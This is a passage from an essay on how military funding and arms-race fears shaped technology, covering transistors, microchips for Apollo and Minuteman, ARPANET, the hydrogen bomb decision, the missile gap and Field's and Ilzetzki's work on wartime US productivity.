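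The Army Signal Corps then paid for much of the transistor's development. By 1953 it was funding about half of Bell's transistor research, and that year it paid for a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania. It also subsidised factories for General Electric, Raytheon, RCA and Sylvania. In a 2006 lecture, Ruttan estimated that defence and related buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales in 1960. Brauer answers that the armed forces were merely the most important early adopter of something civilian research had produced. This rebuts the claim that the military invented the transistor, but it is compatible with Ruttan's argument, which depends on the early adopter paying for factories and experience that civilian customers could use later.

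### Chips for missiles and the Moon

An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made a crude one in 1958, but workers had to connect its parts by hand. At about the same time, Robert Noyce and his colleagues at Fairchild Semiconductor found a way to form the connections on the chip itself, which made mass production possible.

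In 1962 NASA, the civilian space agency, chose microchips, then an unproven technology, for the computer that would guide its Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. According to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), these two decisions moved chips into large-scale production, and in 1964 alone Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo. The website History of Computer Communications gives the industry's total shipments and the federal government's purchases, and the difference between them is the sales to all other buyers.

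| Year | All shipments ($ million) | To the federal government ($ million) | To everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought all the chips at first. Its purchases kept growing, but within five years other customers were buying more. We would expect this pattern if early military and space orders made chips cheap enough for other buyers.

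The exact shares are uncertain. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65 per cent, while FedTech reports that NASA was buying 60 per cent of American chips by the mid-1960s. Both can be roughly right only if the magazine counted Apollo as military. It is also unclear whether Apollo or the Minuteman missile programme was using more chips by 1965. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* describes Apollo, which needed 200,000 Fairchild chips, as the largest user through 1965, but according to another of the museum's pages, Minuteman had overtaken it by that year. Electronics World reported that the missile's guidance contractor bought $16 million of chips in 1965, which would be about a fifth of the shipments in the table.

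Prices also fell quickly, but government orders do not explain all of the drop. MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, bought its first 100 Fairchild chips in February 1962 for $43.50 each, according to EEJournal. In April it paid $29.10 each for 200 more, and five weeks later it ordered another 1,000. Texas Instruments was charging $1,000 for each of its hand-built chips and had not yet delivered an order for 64.

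Large orders explain at most the fall in chip prices from $43.50 to $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969, and better manufacturing methods would have produced some of that fall anyway. The two later prices come from a popular account reposted on a web forum under the heading *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, which credits MIT's purchases for NASA with driving the price down from $1,000. That gives the purchases too much credit, because the $1,000 chip and the $43.50 chip came from different companies using different methods, and Fairchild already had its chips in stock when MIT first ordered.

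The armed forces also helped new companies enter the industry. They disliked depending on one supplier and often insisted on a second source for the same part, which spread manufacturing knowledge between firms.

Apollo was a civilian programme, so war may have had little to do with these advances. The economic historian Robert Higgs, in a review reprinted as Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, says that Ruttan studies government subsidies and purchases, and that their military label is "almost incidental". Apollo supports Higgs, because chips got cheaper for a civilian programme just as they did for a missile programme. The best reply is that the military label affected how much money was available. Congress paid for Apollo largely because of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and Higgs accepts that American governments have raised their largest research sums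 for military purposes.

### ARPANET

The Internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to plan in 1966. ARPA helped by paying for years of research with no obvious customer, not by buying a finished product in large numbers. It could also make the first users take part.

The agency funded computer centres at universities and companies, and they kept asking for more machines. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, hired Lawrence Roberts from MIT to link the centres so they could share their existing computers. Roberts used packet switching, which divides a message into small blocks, sends them separately through the network and reassembles them at the other end. Paul Baran of RAND had proposed this method so that military communications could survive an attack. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory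 had developed it independently for commercial use. Neither man had the money or the official support to build a large network.

Some university researchers did not want to connect their computers to the ARPANET, but they all depended on ARPA's money, and Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project, insisted. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a small Massachusetts company, completed the basic elements of the system within nine months of getting the contract. By the end of 1971 the network had 15 sites, and a public demonstration in October 1972 convinced sceptics in the computer and telephone industries that packet switching could work commercially. People shared computers much less than ARPA had expected and used the network mainly for electronic mail.

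Brauer thinks all this could have happened without the military. Scientists would have wanted to connect their computers in any case, and the government could have given the money to the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). By one estimate that Ruttan cites, the Defense Department and the NSF together spent close to $1 billion on what became the Internet between the late 1950s and the early 1990s, or about $30 million a year. A civilian science budget could have covered that, which supports Brauer's view. The NSF did eventually build the main network that replaced ARPANET, which closed in 1990.

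It is more doubtful that anyone else would have paid for a large network in the 1960s. Davies worked for a civilian government laboratory and could not get enough support. From 1972 ARPA tried to hand its network to a commercial operator, but AT&T, which already ran the country's long-distance telephone lines, was not interested. Without ARPA, a large network would probably not have been built until computers were common enough for many organisations to want one.

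Brauer also argues that military secrecy held computing back. That is true of Colossus, but ARPANET is a poor example. In the 1980s the Defense Department spent $20 million to help manufacturers install TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets different networks exchange data. By 1990 almost any computer on the American market could use TCP/IP.

### Ruttan's six technologies

Ruttan at first accepted Nef's sceptical view, and wrote his book "with considerable reluctance". It covers six general-purpose technologies, which people use and improve across most of the economy: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the Internet, and the space industries. He concludes that commercial development of each would have been substantially delayed without military and related research and purchases, and he doubts that nuclear power would have been developed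 at all. In his lecture he gave most weight to purchases, because they moved new technologies quickly through the early stages of learning by doing.

Two of his other cases follow the same pattern as the microchip. By 1823 the government armoury at Harpers Ferry was making guns with fully interchangeable parts, and machine makers spread its methods to other industries. In the 1950s Boeing doubted that early sales of a jet airliner would cover its development cost. An Air Force order for a similar aircraft to refuel bombers in flight solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.

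Private inventors often came first, as José Luis Ricón (2015) stresses in a Nintil blog review of the aircraft chapter. The Wright brothers paid for their own work, while the War Department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, whose aircraft crashed. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both started work on jet engines with their own resources, and the British Air Ministry at first thought Whittle's design too radical. Ricón also warns against reading Ruttan's claim that progress would have been slower as a claim that there would have been none. Ruttan would accept all of this, since he describes the Wrights as self-financed and his argument is mainly about what happened after a device first worked, when armed forces bought it in quantity.

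Higgs fairly objects that Ruttan chose technologies in which he already knew the government had been important. Six cases chosen that way cannot show how often new technologies need military money, and Brauer names several important technologies that Ruttan left out, including the shipping container, modern pharmaceuticals and the electron microscope. But this bias does not make Ruttan's account of any one case wrong. Computers and semiconductors affect so much of the economy that a long delay in those two alone would have mattered.

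Higgs's other main objection is that Ruttan never works out the net benefit of this spending. Ruttan has no good answer, since he agrees that military research imposed "very heavy opportunity costs" and doubts that economists can measure its overall effect rigorously. His evidence is therefore much better suited to showing that particular technologies came sooner than to showing that the whole economy grew faster.

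### Computing without the wars

Ruttan ends his book with an imagined history of computing in which the Second World War and the Cold War either never happened or had no effect on commercial technology. He admits that its dates are "clearly subjective".

| Event | What happened | Ruttan's date without military influence |
|---|---|---|
| First working transistor | 1947 | 1947 |
| First commercial electronic computer | 1951–52 | 1960 |
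| Mass-producible microchip | 1958–59 | 1968 |
| Minicomputer | 1959 | 1980 |
| Microcomputer | Mid-1970s | 1983 |
| Computer for routing packets in a network | 1969 | 1992 |
| Web browser | 1990 | 2002 |

The implied delay is 21 years for the minicomputer, a cheaper machine about the size of a refrigerator, but only about eight years for the microcomputer that replaced it. Ruttan does not explain why the delay would have shrunk so quickly. He may have thought military money mattered less by then, since he writes elsewhere that it played only an indirect role in the microcomputer's development.

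Some of the dates also make civilian demand look weaker than it was. Ruttan dates the first commercial use of the transistor to 1965, but companies were selling transistor hearing aids by 1953 and transistor pocket radios by 1954. The Signal Corps had helped pay for transistor factories by then, so these products might have come later without its support, but the demand for smaller hearing aids did not depend on war.

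The British catering company J. Lyons built its own computer and was using it for office work by the end of 1951, nine years before Ruttan's date for the first commercial machine. Military research had some influence on Lyons too, because its managers became interested in computers on a 1947 visit to the United States, where they met one of ENIAC's developers.

Ruttan also cites the historians Kenneth Flamm, who thinks the computer would have developed "far slower" without military purchases, and Paul Edwards, who thinks it would have come a decade or more later in America without the war effort. A delay of roughly five to ten years seems reasonable to me for the first commercial computers and cheap chips, given the prototypes, the private inventions and how quickly civilian buyers followed.

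 The delay for computer networks could have been longer, because it would have depended on when some civilian agency decided to pay for one.

### Whether it would take another war

Ruttan did not expect military purchases to produce such technologies again. By the time he wrote, defence orders made up a much smaller share of the American economy, and the armed forces were concentrating on short-term needs because few strategists expected another war between great powers. Mergers had also cut the number of defence contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. He thought officials could no longer spend as freely as Groves had on the bomb or as Joseph Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had on computer research.

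Ruttan did not think private companies would replace military funding. Most of the six technologies he studied needed decades of support before they could cover their costs, and he argued that managers can seldom wait even ten years for a return. When he asked whether it would take a major war, or the threat of one, to mobilise enough money and talent, he answered only that "it may". He also doubted that the American defence industry could still respond to such an effort, or that the results would be commercially useful. He expected fifty years of small improvements and slower growth.

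Private spending on AI in the 2020s is hard to reconcile with his view of what companies will pay for, and exceptions already existed when he wrote. In 1960 the Japanese government declared computers a strategic industry, and over about 25 years it helped build a computer industry that could compete with the American one, with very little military buying. Japan was catching up with IBM, so this does not prove that a civilian programme could have led the way, but it shows that a government can support manufacturers through a long period of learning without ordering weapons from them.

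Ruttan's own lecture contains another exception, molecular biology and biotechnology, which he expected to be the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. For more than thirty years from the late 1930s, private foundations, civilian science agencies and the national energy laboratories paid for almost all of the research behind them. When the American and Soviet militaries began to explore biological weapons based on this work, they had to seek expertise in university and health laboratories.

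## Fear of a rival and the Cold War arms programmes

Most American military spending on missiles, computers and microchips after 1945 came in years when the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other. Governments paid for this work because of what they thought a rival was doing. A false belief about a rival can speed up weapons research as much as a true one until somebody corrects it.

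### The German bomb that Allied scientists feared

Allied fear of a German atomic bomb was at first based on good evidence. By the end of April 1939, according to the New York Review of Books, German scientists had told their Army that uranium fission might make a new kind of explosive. By August the Army had a research programme, and in October its director, Kurt Diebner, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. He told the institute's Dutch head, Peter Debye, to do war work or leave the country, and Debye left. Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists alive, had already joined the project.

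The historian Mark Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. But German Army Ordnance had already reviewed its research after the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, concluded that uranium could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats that meeting as the end of the idea of a German bomb. The US Army took over the American project two months later, so large-scale American spending began just after Germany had decided against spending on that scale.

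German physicists used fear of a rival too. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes how they had to "sell" their research after the Army gave it up, because they stood to lose their exemption from service at the front. They did not promise a bomb, but they stressed how powerful one would be and warned that the Americans were apparently working on it. Speer agreed to support them generously, though only for research. Heisenberg's warning was correct but kept only a small reactor project going, while the Allied belief about Germany, which was out of date by mid-1942, helped to justify some of the largest factories in the world. Each country's resources evidently mattered more than whether its fear was accurate.

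American officials were also less preoccupied with Germany than their scientists were. *Always the Target*, from IEER, an American institute that studies nuclear policy, reports that officials discussed Germany as the first target in May 1943 and apparently rejected it. One reason was that German scientists could have learned more than Japanese ones from a bomb that failed to explode. David Hawkins, the historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, said the scientists there did not know about this discussion.

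### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote about forty years later, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he said in an interview kept by the National Security Archive that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

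In late 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers confronted him with a file claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

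Few others asked whether they should continue, according to the CERN Courier. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most of the scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Rotblat had left the project, and he may have judged those who stayed too harshly, since the war in the Pacific was still killing thousands of people. But the project did outlast its original justification, as Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Los Alamos tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

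### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Herbert York (1975) points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years. Politicians and officials had forgotten this estimate or never heard it, and the news came as a shock.

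Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with the "Super", a thermonuclear bomb that would burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had worked on the theory since 1942, at low priority and without finding a practical design. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against it. None of the eight members present supported the proposal, although they put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

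Opponents of the Super argued in part that such a large bomb would have few uses. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. Because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy, many small bombs do more damage than one large bomb of the same total energy. American cities were also better targets for a Super than Soviet ones. Opponents noted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and that the Soviet Union had hardly any other city big enough to need such a bomb.

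The committee's main objection was moral. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the weapon's explosive power had no upper limit, and six members wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to build it, and expected that other countries could detect a test without inspectors. All eight thought the American stock of fission bombs was large enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a Super. They also recommended building more fission bombs and working on "boosted" ones, which use a little fusion fuel to burn uranium or plutonium more efficiently.

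Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, replied in a letter to President Truman. He argued that the advisers were inconsistent, because they had no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and no reason to doubt its military value if it was wholly new. He calculated that one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal 143 fission bombs, and said it could miss by ten miles and still serve its purpose. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that did equal damage. He put the cost at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the wartime bomb project. Above all, he thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviets had the weapon first.

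On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to the New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. American motives included leverage as well as fear. That April *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, warned that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of attack, but it also expected an American lead to let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union.

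McMahon's letter gives a rough measure of the acceleration. He wrote that before the Soviet test the Commission had planned for a Super by about 1958, and that intensive work might now produce one in early 1952. The first full-scale test, Mike, took place in November 1952, and in March 1954 the Americans tested a version that an aircraft could carry. Compared with the planned date of 1958, the decision appears to have saved four to six years. But that date was little more than a hope, because nobody had a workable design when the Commission drew up its plan.

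Money could not guarantee a workable design, either. The physicists spent the first year on an approach that would not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in March 1951. York writes that the idea came to them during the final calculations for an experiment the government had added to its test programme in response to the Soviet bomb. This is decent evidence that the larger effort helped, although someone might have had the same idea while working on boosted bombs.

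Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, refused in February 1950 to work on the hydrogen bomb but later joined the project, hoping to prove the weapon impossible. Once the new design appeared, he came to regard the bomb as inevitable and played a key part in building it.

### If Truman had said no

*What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses two alternative histories that York worked out. York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, founded to speed up work on hydrogen bombs, so he had no obvious reason to belittle Truman's decision. In both histories, the United States declines to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union continues its own hydrogen bomb work. In August 1953, as in reality, the Soviets test a 400-kiloton bomb that draws some of its energy from fusion but cannot be scaled up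 to megatons. Alarmed, the United States starts a crash programme, which has better computers and more experimental data than the real one had and succeeds in two to three years.

| First test of a multi-megaton bomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
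| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the two countries would have reached the weapon at almost the same time. York thought a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because building a large stock of weapons takes years after a first test. In 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 200. The Americans had also tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, which was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. Wellerstein is "more or less convinced" that refusing would not have led to disaster, though he leaves open whether the crash programme sped anything up.

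York expected a later Soviet bomb in his more probable history because Mike had helped the Soviets. The test showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to that design. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled their analysis of the fallout, but such analysis was possible. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews concluded in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the British learned the key to the hydrogen bomb from debris that the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had urged the government to delay Mike, partly because they feared what its fallout would reveal. A country that races to build a weapon can therefore help its rivals get one sooner.

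The Soviet effort was real, however. York states that both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, after years of study. McMahon was right that the Soviets were working on the weapon, but probably wrong about what would happen if they got it first. York gave a lasting agreement not to build it much less than an even chance, but still thought it worth trying. A delay of a few years would have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

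### The missile gap

By October 1957 the Soviet Union had a working intercontinental missile and a satellite in orbit, while the first American Atlas missiles were failing their tests. In November the Gaither committee, a group of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The supposed Soviet lead in missiles became known as the missile gap. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there and not joining the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it.

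The forecasts were far too high. Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) gives the figures he saw in 1958 and the number he learned three years later.

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| 1958 forecast for 1959, if the Soviets made a crash effort | Several hundred |
| 1958 forecast for 1960–61, "almost certainly" | Several hundred |
| 1958 forecast for later in the 1960s | Thousands |
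| Estimate in 1961, as Ellsberg recalled it | 4 |
| American missiles in 1961, for comparison | About 40 |

The declassified American intelligence estimate of September 1961 puts the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, a less exact figure than Ellsberg remembered. On either figure, the Soviets had only a small fraction of the missiles the Americans had feared.

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", although he had decided not to build many of the first type, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The highest forecasts came from the Air Force, which would have received most of the new missiles, and the Army and Navy doubted them. Film from the first spy satellites, which began to arrive in August 1960, settled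 the question within about a year.

Atlas had held top priority since the mid-1950s, before anyone spoke of a missile gap, so the scare can have done little to speed up the invention of the intercontinental missile. It had more effect on production and on the next generation of weapons. After Sputnik, the Navy brought forward its first Polaris missile submarine from 1963 to 1960, and in 1958 the Air Force began developing Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that crews could launch within minutes. As at Los Alamos, the work continued after the original reason for it had gone. The government knew by the end of 1961 that the gap did not exist, but still deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

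An earlier scare, over bombers, had also rested on an overestimate. In the mid-1950s American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviets made only 93 of the type that had caused most of the alarm.

### Were these races a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, and Christian Ruhl draw a warning from the German bomb and the missile gap in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In both cases, they argue, some of the ablest people of their generation wrongly believed they were in a race, and so brought forward immensely destructive weapons. Without the American bomb project, Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal, and the Soviet bomb would have taken longer. The missile programme hastened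 a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They do not think every race is mistaken, but they want governments to find out what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme of their own.

They think this error is especially likely with software because software is hard for outsiders to verify. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to spend heavily on matching something that does not exist. In 2022, they thought much of the talk in Washington of an "AI gap" with China was exaggerated, since the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips.

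The usual reply is that these races look mistaken only in hindsight. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* accepts that it might have been better never to build the atomic bomb, but says it is hard to see how anyone could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941, when German physicists knew as much about fission as the Allies did. Belfield and Ruhl largely agree and write that the American scientists were "surely right" in 1942 given how little they knew.

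A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its enemy is building a decisive weapon. If the enemy is building one and the government does nothing, the government loses 100 units. A crash programme prevents that loss but brings a loss of 5 units, counting both money and added danger. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 20 units, so the government should race, although it will probably turn out that it had no need to. But if a spy could first establish the truth, the government would race only one time in five, and its average loss would fall from 5 units to 1. The information would therefore be worth 4 units. The case for racing weakens further if the programme provokes or helps the enemy, as Mike may have done.

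By this standard, the Allied scientists had good reason to start in 1941 and much less reason to continue after the end of 1944. Better intelligence might not have stopped the project in 1942, however. The United States was also at war with Japan, and Groves had the Soviet Union in mind by early 1944, so the government might have continued, but more slowly. The fear of Soviet missiles was understandable in 1958, when nobody could count them, but hard to defend by the end of 1961.

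Belfield and Ruhl's claim that the missile race made the world more dangerous is less well supported. The race shortened warning times and would have made a war more destructive. But Polaris submarines were hard for an enemy to find, so they reduced the pressure on a president to fire before Soviet missiles landed. Governments also underestimate their rivals. According to McMahon, American and British intelligence had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb three years later than it came, and the surprise gave supporters of the Super a chance to push for it.

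### Do threatened countries innovate more?

Two studies have examined whether external threats usually speed up technology, which a few dramatic cases cannot show. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor tries to explain why some countries are much better than others at science and technology. He measures their performance mainly by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, and by scientific publications. He finds that no particular set of domestic institutions or policies accounts for the differences.

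Taylor's alternative is "creative insecurity". New technology costs money and meets resistance from the people it harms, such as workers whose skills lose their value. Taylor argues that a country will override this resistance when it fears foreign enemies or the loss of vital imports more than it fears conflict at home. Taiwan and Israel fit the theory well, since both have dangerous neighbours and strong high-technology industries. Pakistan has also faced a powerful enemy since its foundation but has produced few inventions, which Taylor can explain by its severe internal divisions. But threats and internal tensions are hard to measure independently, so a supporter of the theory can too easily decide which was greater after seeing how much the country invented.

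Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, study how quickly countries adopt technologies, most of which come from abroad. They combine about two hundred years of data on the use of new technologies in many countries with a measure of how far the world's military and industrial strength is concentrated in one or two states. Governments have more reason to fear falling behind when concentration is low and several states are closely matched. Milner and Solstad find that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated, and that changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption. They also find that governments did more to promote new technology when they worried about foreign competition.

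The order of events makes it less likely that faster adoption caused the change in the balance of power. But the world has only one balance of power at a time, so data from a hundred countries in the same year are not a hundred separate tests. Two centuries contain only a few large shifts in concentration, and anything else that changed in the same decades, such as trade or an unusually useful invention, could produce a similar pattern. Adoption also differs from invention, since a government that builds railways or telephone lines because it fears its neighbours spreads technology sooner without inventing anything. The study therefore supports the idea that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, but provides little evidence on whether it brings forward new weapons.

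### India after its war with China

The history of India's nuclear programme only weakly supports Tse's example of the 1962 war with China. India set up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply the research reactor that later made the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, and the reactor was running by 1960. Before the war, the Indian government had also approved a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. After India's defeat, an opposition party called for an Indian bomb, but Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru refused, and most of the extra military spending went to conventional forces.

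China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had a clearer effect. Within weeks Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, allowed scientists to begin studying a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful purposes, but India did not start a crash programme. Work slowed after Shastri and the head of the atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, both died in January 1966, and India did not test a device until May 1974, almost ten years after China's test. The war probably made the Chinese bomb more frightening, but India was responding to a weapon that its rival already had.

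## What war slows down

Governments got bombs, rockets and computers sooner partly by taking people and materials away from other work. Nef and later sceptics thought the losses outweighed the gains, and the United States in the Second World War is a good test of their view. No enemy bombed its factories, and no other country was as successful at war production. If the war held back civilian progress there, it probably held it back at least as much in countries that were bombed or invaded.

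### More output, lower productivity

*World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) rejects many economists' view that American industry learned to work more efficiently by making so many weapons during the war. Manufacturers built over 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945. The paper quotes the economist Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that because "People do not forget," the lessons of wartime production lasted and spread throughout manufacturing.

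*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period, and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. At these rates, the same labour and capital produced about 18 per cent less in 1945 than in 1941, and about 9 per cent less in 1948. Output rose enormously during the war, but the labour and capital used to produce it rose more.

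The method is simple, as Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, explains. He subtracts the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output, giving labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

Between 1941 and 1948, output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, hours of work by 1.94 per cent and capital by 6.75 per cent. Total factor productivity therefore fell by 1.40 per cent a year.

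The result depends heavily on counting factories that the government built. Field's 2018 version counted only private capital, which grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and found that TFP fell by 0.55 per cent a year. The whole difference between that figure and the larger fall comes from adding the government's plants. A critic could say that many of those plants were of little use in 1948, so counting them in full exaggerates the decline. Field could answer that they should count because the war left them behind. Even the smaller fall contrasts sharply with the years 1929 to 1941, when manufacturing TFP grew by about 3 per cent a year.

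Field prefers to compare 1941 with 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years. When Pearl Harbor was attacked in December 1941, the United States had done barely 5 per cent of its real defence spending for 1940 to 1945. The figures for the war years are much less certain. Munitions made up roughly 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 and had no market price, so economists have to assume how weapon prices changed to work out how much of the rise in spending was extra output. Field uses the prices of consumer goods. A later government index shows defence prices falling, which would make wartime productivity look better, but government economists during the war had assumed that munitions prices were flat. The fall of 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948 is therefore much better established than the wartime fall of 5.1 per cent.

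### Why the experience did not last

Field's main explanation is that factories suddenly had to make things they had never made before. On 22 February 1942 the United States stopped making passenger cars, commercial trucks and car parts. Manufacturers sent half-finished assemblies and many specialised tools to be melted down, and car workers had to learn to build tanks and aircraft. Much of American industry went through this kind of change at once. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) compares it with Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A, when the company's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927.

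Shortages made matters worse. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off 97 per cent of America's natural rubber supply, and German submarines stopped the tankers that carried oil to the East Coast. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) describes factories that halted because they lacked raw materials or a single component, such as a heat exchanger. Companies responded by hoarding whatever they could get, which left others short too.

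In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Field says that productivity improved between 1942 and 1943 as workers gained experience, but not enough to offset the losses of 1942. It fell again in 1944, when factories changed products a second time, and in 1945, when the armed forces cancelled their orders.

Most of what the workers had learned applied only to products that the country soon stopped making. Transport equipment other than cars, mainly aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent in 1948. Eighteen shipyards had built 2,710 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo vessel, and nobody has since needed so many similar ships so quickly. Towards the end of the war, pilots flew some new aircraft straight from the factory to Arizona to be scrapped. Much of the machinery was scrapped too, because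 mass production had relied on tools that could do only one job.

Meanwhile the country neglected other investment. Government capital such as roads, bridges, water systems and dams grew by 4.17 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, but by only 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Builders started 619,500 non-farm homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

The best evidence on the other side comes from the aircraft industry. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied monthly reports from 61 plants that made 83 models of aircraft. The reports recorded the hours of work that went into the last aircraft each plant delivered that month, and the floor space in use, which served as a measure of capital.

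Earlier economists had described learning by doing in aircraft plants. But the armed forces gave more orders to plants they expected to do well, so high productivity may have led to more experience, as well as experience leading to higher productivity. Ilzetzki used changes in strategy to address this problem. When the Air Force needed more bombers, for example, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. He therefore predicted each production line's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft in all other plants.

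Ilzetzki found that an extra 1 per cent of demand raised a production line's total factor productivity by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain was twice as large in plants that had been using their capital most intensively at the start of the war. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by running longer, while a plant near its limit has to find a better method. Plants under pressure switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines. They also subcontracted more work and tried harder to keep staff from leaving or missing shifts.

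Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because they compare different things. Ilzetzki compares production lines in the same month, so his method removes the effect of anything that affected them all equally, such as a national shortage. It also follows each model separately, which leaves out much of the cost of changing from one model to the next. Field includes those costs, along with those of every factory that had to stop making a familiar product.

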